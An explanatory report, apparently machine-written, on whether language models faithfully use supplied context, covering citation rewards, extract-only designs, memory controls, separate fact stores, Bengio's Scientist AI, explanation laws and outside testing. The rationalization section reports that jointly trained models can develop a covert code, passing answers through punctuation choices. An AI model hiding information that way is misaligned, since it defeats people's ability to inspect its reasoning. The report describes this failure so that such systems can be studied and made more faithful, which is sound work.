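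Supporters of context training think better training data can help. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that training only against misleading material can teach a model to distrust all context. Its method therefore uses matched sets, in which the context is sometimes correct, sometimes misleading and sometimes irrelevant. Matching is important because, as *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) explains, a model can learn to recognise the dataset when passages that contain an answer come from one dataset and those that don't come from another. It can then answer or decline on that basis without judging whether the passage is sufficient.

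They can also point out that the training need not damage a model's memory. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) reports that its method, CANOE, left models about as accurate as before on questions without a passage. But because that test includes no passages, it can't show whether a model follows false ones. Following a passage more closely also doesn't mean understanding it better. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that an earlier method reduced unfaithful answers by 8.6% on average, while misreadings of the passage rose by as much as 12.8%.

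### Rewarding citations that make a difference

If training that rewards right answers doesn't produce faithful citations, developers can reward the citations themselves. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal tests to do this. For a statement *r*, the full context *C* and the cited sentences *E*, the reward is

reward = ln P(*r* | *E* alone) − ln P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

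The reward for a set of citations is high if the model would still make the statement after reading only the cited sentences, but probably would not after reading only the rest of the text. The researchers had a model propose ten sets of citations for each statement, kept the set with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer such sets. Since citing more text was an easy way to raise the reward, they also balanced the lengths of the citations in the training examples.

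Combining the training with a final selection among ten sets of citations raised the citation score from 73.8 to 79.1. The score is based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the gain shows that the citations supported the statements better. The researchers rewarded causal influence but didn't separately measure it on new answers.

The reward also almost disappears for facts the model already knows, which are the ones it is most likely to recall first and cite afterwards. Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.95 when it has only the cited page to go on. If it has never seen the fact before, the probability without the page might be 0.01, and the reward is ln(0.95/0.01), or about 4.6. If it remembers the fact, the probability without the page might be 0.90, and the reward is only about 0.05.

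SelfCite also changes only the citation, not the statement. It can teach a model to cite the sentences that affected an answer, but it doesn't make the answer depend on them. *RSAT* (2026), which trains small models to cite cells in a table, suggests that answers and citations can improve separately. Without the reward for faithfulness, one model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, but its answers were just as accurate.

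### Showing the model only the extract

A developer can show a model only the text it should use, instead of training it to rely on that text. In a select-then-answer system, one model reads all the documents and extracts a passage, and a second model sees only the question and that passage. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), by Sarthak Jain, Sarah Wiegreffe, Yuval Pinter and Byron Wallace, proposed a system of this kind. The four had disagreed in 2019 about whether attention explains a model's output. Their selector could use attention to pick out words even if attention was a poor explanation, because the second model would see no other words from the documents.

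For a question *q*, documents *D* and extract *s*, the probability of an answer *y* is

P(*y* | *q*, *D*) = sum over every possible *s* of P(*s* | *q*, *D*) × P(*y* | *q*, *s*)

The last term doesn't contain *D*, so once the selector has chosen an extract, changing the rest of the documents can't alter the answer unless it changes the extract. This holds however large or opaque the second model is, and investigators don't need an experiment to establish it. They already know part of the causal route, because anything from the documents must pass through text that a person can read.

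The other documents can still affect which extract the selector chooses. If a hospital's file contains an early potassium result and a later correction, the selector may pass on only the early one, so the reader of the extract never sees the correction. The selector may also work out the answer itself and choose an extract that signals it. When the two models are trained together, they can develop a code in which the selector picks a comma for one answer and a full stop for the other. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), by Mo Yu and others, describes this kind of failure.

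The design also doesn't stop the second model from answering from memory, because P(*y* | *q*, *s*) depends on that model's weights as well as on the extract. Even if the extract is "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the model may still answer from memory. One remedy is to disguise the names. In a 2015 reading test based on news stories, Karl Moritz Hermann and others replaced people and places with arbitrary labels so that models could not answer from general knowledge. This works for simple look-ups, but not for a doctor who wants the model to recognise a drug and remember its side effects.

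ProbeRAG's first step is a looser version of this design, and removing that step lowered the score on questions with several false facts from 87.7% to 79.4%. But in this step GPT-4o rewrites the passage as separate statements, so it could add something from its own memory. The guarantee depends on how accurate the extraction is, which is easiest to check if the extract is an exact quotation.

A developer can also try to turn memory down. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, added a small control to each MLP, the part of a layer where much of the recall of facts seems to happen:

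vector after the MLP = vector before it + α × MLP update

α can vary between 0 and 2 at each layer and token, and training rewards settings that lead to faithful answers. The model's original weights don't change. With Qwen3-8B, the share of ConFiQA answers that followed the false passage rose from 27.2% to 28.6% on single-fact questions and from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-step ones. The control therefore shifts the balance a little, and even a setting of zero would not remove memory completely, because attention heads also store facts.

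Results like these are hard to compare between papers. For Qwen3-8B with no extra training, *SPARK* reports 18.5% on the questions with several false facts, while *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports 50.2%. The prompts or the scoring must have been very different.

### Keeping facts in a separate store

A more ambitious design keeps facts outside the model's weights, where people can inspect and edit them. An early example is kNN-LM, which Urvashi Khandelwal and others presented in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). It saves an activation for each position in a collection of text, along with the word that came next. When the model is predicting a word, software finds the saved activations most similar to the current one and turns the words that followed them into a second prediction. The final probability is a mixture:

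P(word) = λ × P_store(word) + (1 − λ) × P_model(word)

If the store's weight λ is 0.25, and the store gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 while the model gives it 0.8, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.225 + 0.6 = 0.825. Anyone can read the store's contribution, 0.225, directly from this sum. An ordinary transformer also adds contributions from memory and the page, but it doesn't keep them separate.

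That doesn't mean the answer needed the store, since the model would still have output "Berlin" without it. The model's weights also determine which saved activations count as similar, and a fixed λ gives a reliable entry the same weight as a mistaken one. The design guarantees an exact account of only the last step.

Developers have to keep facts out of the weights to make the store necessary. Linxi Zhao and others (2025) tried this with what they call large memory language models. They moved facts from the training text into a database and taught the model to look them up. They did not train the model to predict the values the database returned, so training did less to make it memorise them. If this worked perfectly, an answer with a look-up could not also have come from memory, and the hardest case would disappear. It can't work perfectly on ordinary text, because the process will miss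 some facts and a model can infer others from the text that remains.

Parametric RAG converts each retrieved document into a small set of weight changes. Software can add or remove a document's changes as a unit, so the method looks like another separable store. But *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* rates it as hard to interpret and update, and notes that the conversion loses details. It also suggests that some of the reported benefit may have come from a change in style. In one example, a correct but detailed answer from an ordinary system scored 0.33 for matching the expected words, while a short answer from parametric RAG scored 1. Removing a document's weight changes could thus alter how the model writes as well as what it knows.

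People who favour storing facts separately from the model's weights can fairly reply that no other design makes correction so easy. An editor can change one entry and see whether the answers change. The editor still has to check the answers, because a copy of the old fact may remain in the weights.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* would try to explain the world, not act in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

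P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

This is Bayes' rule on a very large scale. A theory gains probability if it predicts the data well and is simple. Nobody could add up all the theories directly, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result. The system would treat what people have written as something to explain, not automatically as true. For example, a company might have issued a press release because its claim is right or because the company wanted people to believe it.

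The proposal depends mainly on the claim about weight. More computing power is supposed to make the system's probabilities more accurate, because the network would approximate the ideal answer more closely.

There is some mathematics behind the idea. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and others examined what such a system could guarantee without knowing which theory is true. One of their results is that the true theory is unlikely to lose too much of its probability. For any small number δ,

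chance that P(true theory | data) ever falls below δ × P(true theory) ≤ δ

If δ is 5%, a true theory that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1 in 20,000. A cautious overseer could therefore consider every theory that has kept at least 5% of its starting probability, and block an action if any of them predicts serious harm. But the result assumes that the true theory is among those given a starting probability and that the probabilities are calculated exactly. It doesn't show that a trained network would closely approximate those probabilities.

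Two tests can find errors in the network's probabilities, but neither can show that the probabilities rest on the data. The first is whether they are consistent with each other. In the allergy example, a system that starts at 80% and accepts the stated accuracy of the test has to reach one third after a negative result. If it reports 60% instead, at least one of its numbers is wrong. If it reports one third, its numbers are consistent, but they could all be made up. The second test compares its probabilities with what happens, using questions whose answers came after its training. This shows whether the probabilities are accurate across many questions, but not what any one of them is based on.

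Another difficulty is that the "data" in the formula includes everything the system trained on. An investigator can test whether a probability depended on a document in the input by removing the document and running the system again. Testing a document in the training data requires retraining the system without it, or estimating the result of doing so. The proposal therefore moves part of the problem from the input to the training data, where experiments require far more resources.

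Today's language models give mixed evidence about whether the plan is realistic. They were poor at judging the biology hypotheses of Igoe, Grand and colleagues, but training for accurate probabilities helped one small model. Supporters of Scientist AI can reasonably say that chatbots do badly because nobody trained them mainly for this. They can also argue that explicit theories would be easier for people to inspect than activations. That would be an advantage as long as the network calculates its answers from the theories it displays, rather than writing the theories afterwards to fit the answers.

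### Rules that require a stated basis

Some laws already require an explanation of an automated decision, but they differ in whether the explanation has to be faithful. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and the official commentary says these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not meet this requirement. If a language model made the decision, the lender would need evidence of what affected it beyond the model's own account.

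Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision. It applies when the decision is based on certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The text doesn't mention the system's internal computation, so an organisation could probably comply by explaining what information the system received and how staff used its output.

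US medical device law takes a third approach. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation if it meets conditions that include letting the doctor "independently review the basis for such recommendations". This condition seems closer to requiring a correct citation than a faithful one, since the doctor can judge a recommendation by reading the guideline given as its basis, without knowing what the model computed.

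*Commit or Abstain?* notes that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The rule would make the person using the AI tool responsible for checking, and it would catch false citations whether or not a model produced them.

### Testing without looking inside

An organisation that needs to know whether its system uses evidence can test this from outside, by running the same questions with different evidence. For a hospital that wants treatment advice to follow the potassium level in a patient's record, the runs might be:

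| What the model receives | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The question without the record | Reply that it needs the potassium level |
| The record, with a level of 4.1 | Recommend no change |
| The same record, with 6.1 wherever 4.1 appeared | Recommend treatment |
| Another patient's record | Decline to use it |

If the model recommends no change even without the record, the same recommendation for a level of 4.1 is no evidence that it read the record. The instructions should be the same in every run, which was not possible in Fasolino's comparison.

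*HealthContradict* (2025), a test built on medical questions, turns such comparisons into two rates:

over-reliance on memory = share of questions wrong without a document that stay wrong with a correct one

vulnerability to misleading context = share of questions right without a document that become wrong with a false one

Suppose a model gets 80 of 200 questions wrong without a document, and still gets 8 of those wrong when given a correct one. Its over-reliance on memory is 8/80, or 10%. If a false document makes it fail 30 of the 120 questions it had got right, its vulnerability is 30/120, or 25%. When a developer reports both rates, readers can see whether one improved while the other got worse, as can happen when developers train a model to obey or resist its context.

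The organisation then has to state how widely the result applies. Suppose the hospital changes the potassium level in 200 randomly chosen records, and the advice fails to change in 6 of them. The observed failure rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it is below 6%, and the hospital could report that limit for this version of the model and this type of record.

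This figure can't show what produced any one recommendation. It also comes from records the hospital altered, so applying it to ordinary records assumes that the model uses an unsurprising level as reliably as a surprising one. It holds only for the system the hospital tested, so the hospital needs to run the test again if the vendor updates the model or someone changes the search system or the instructions.
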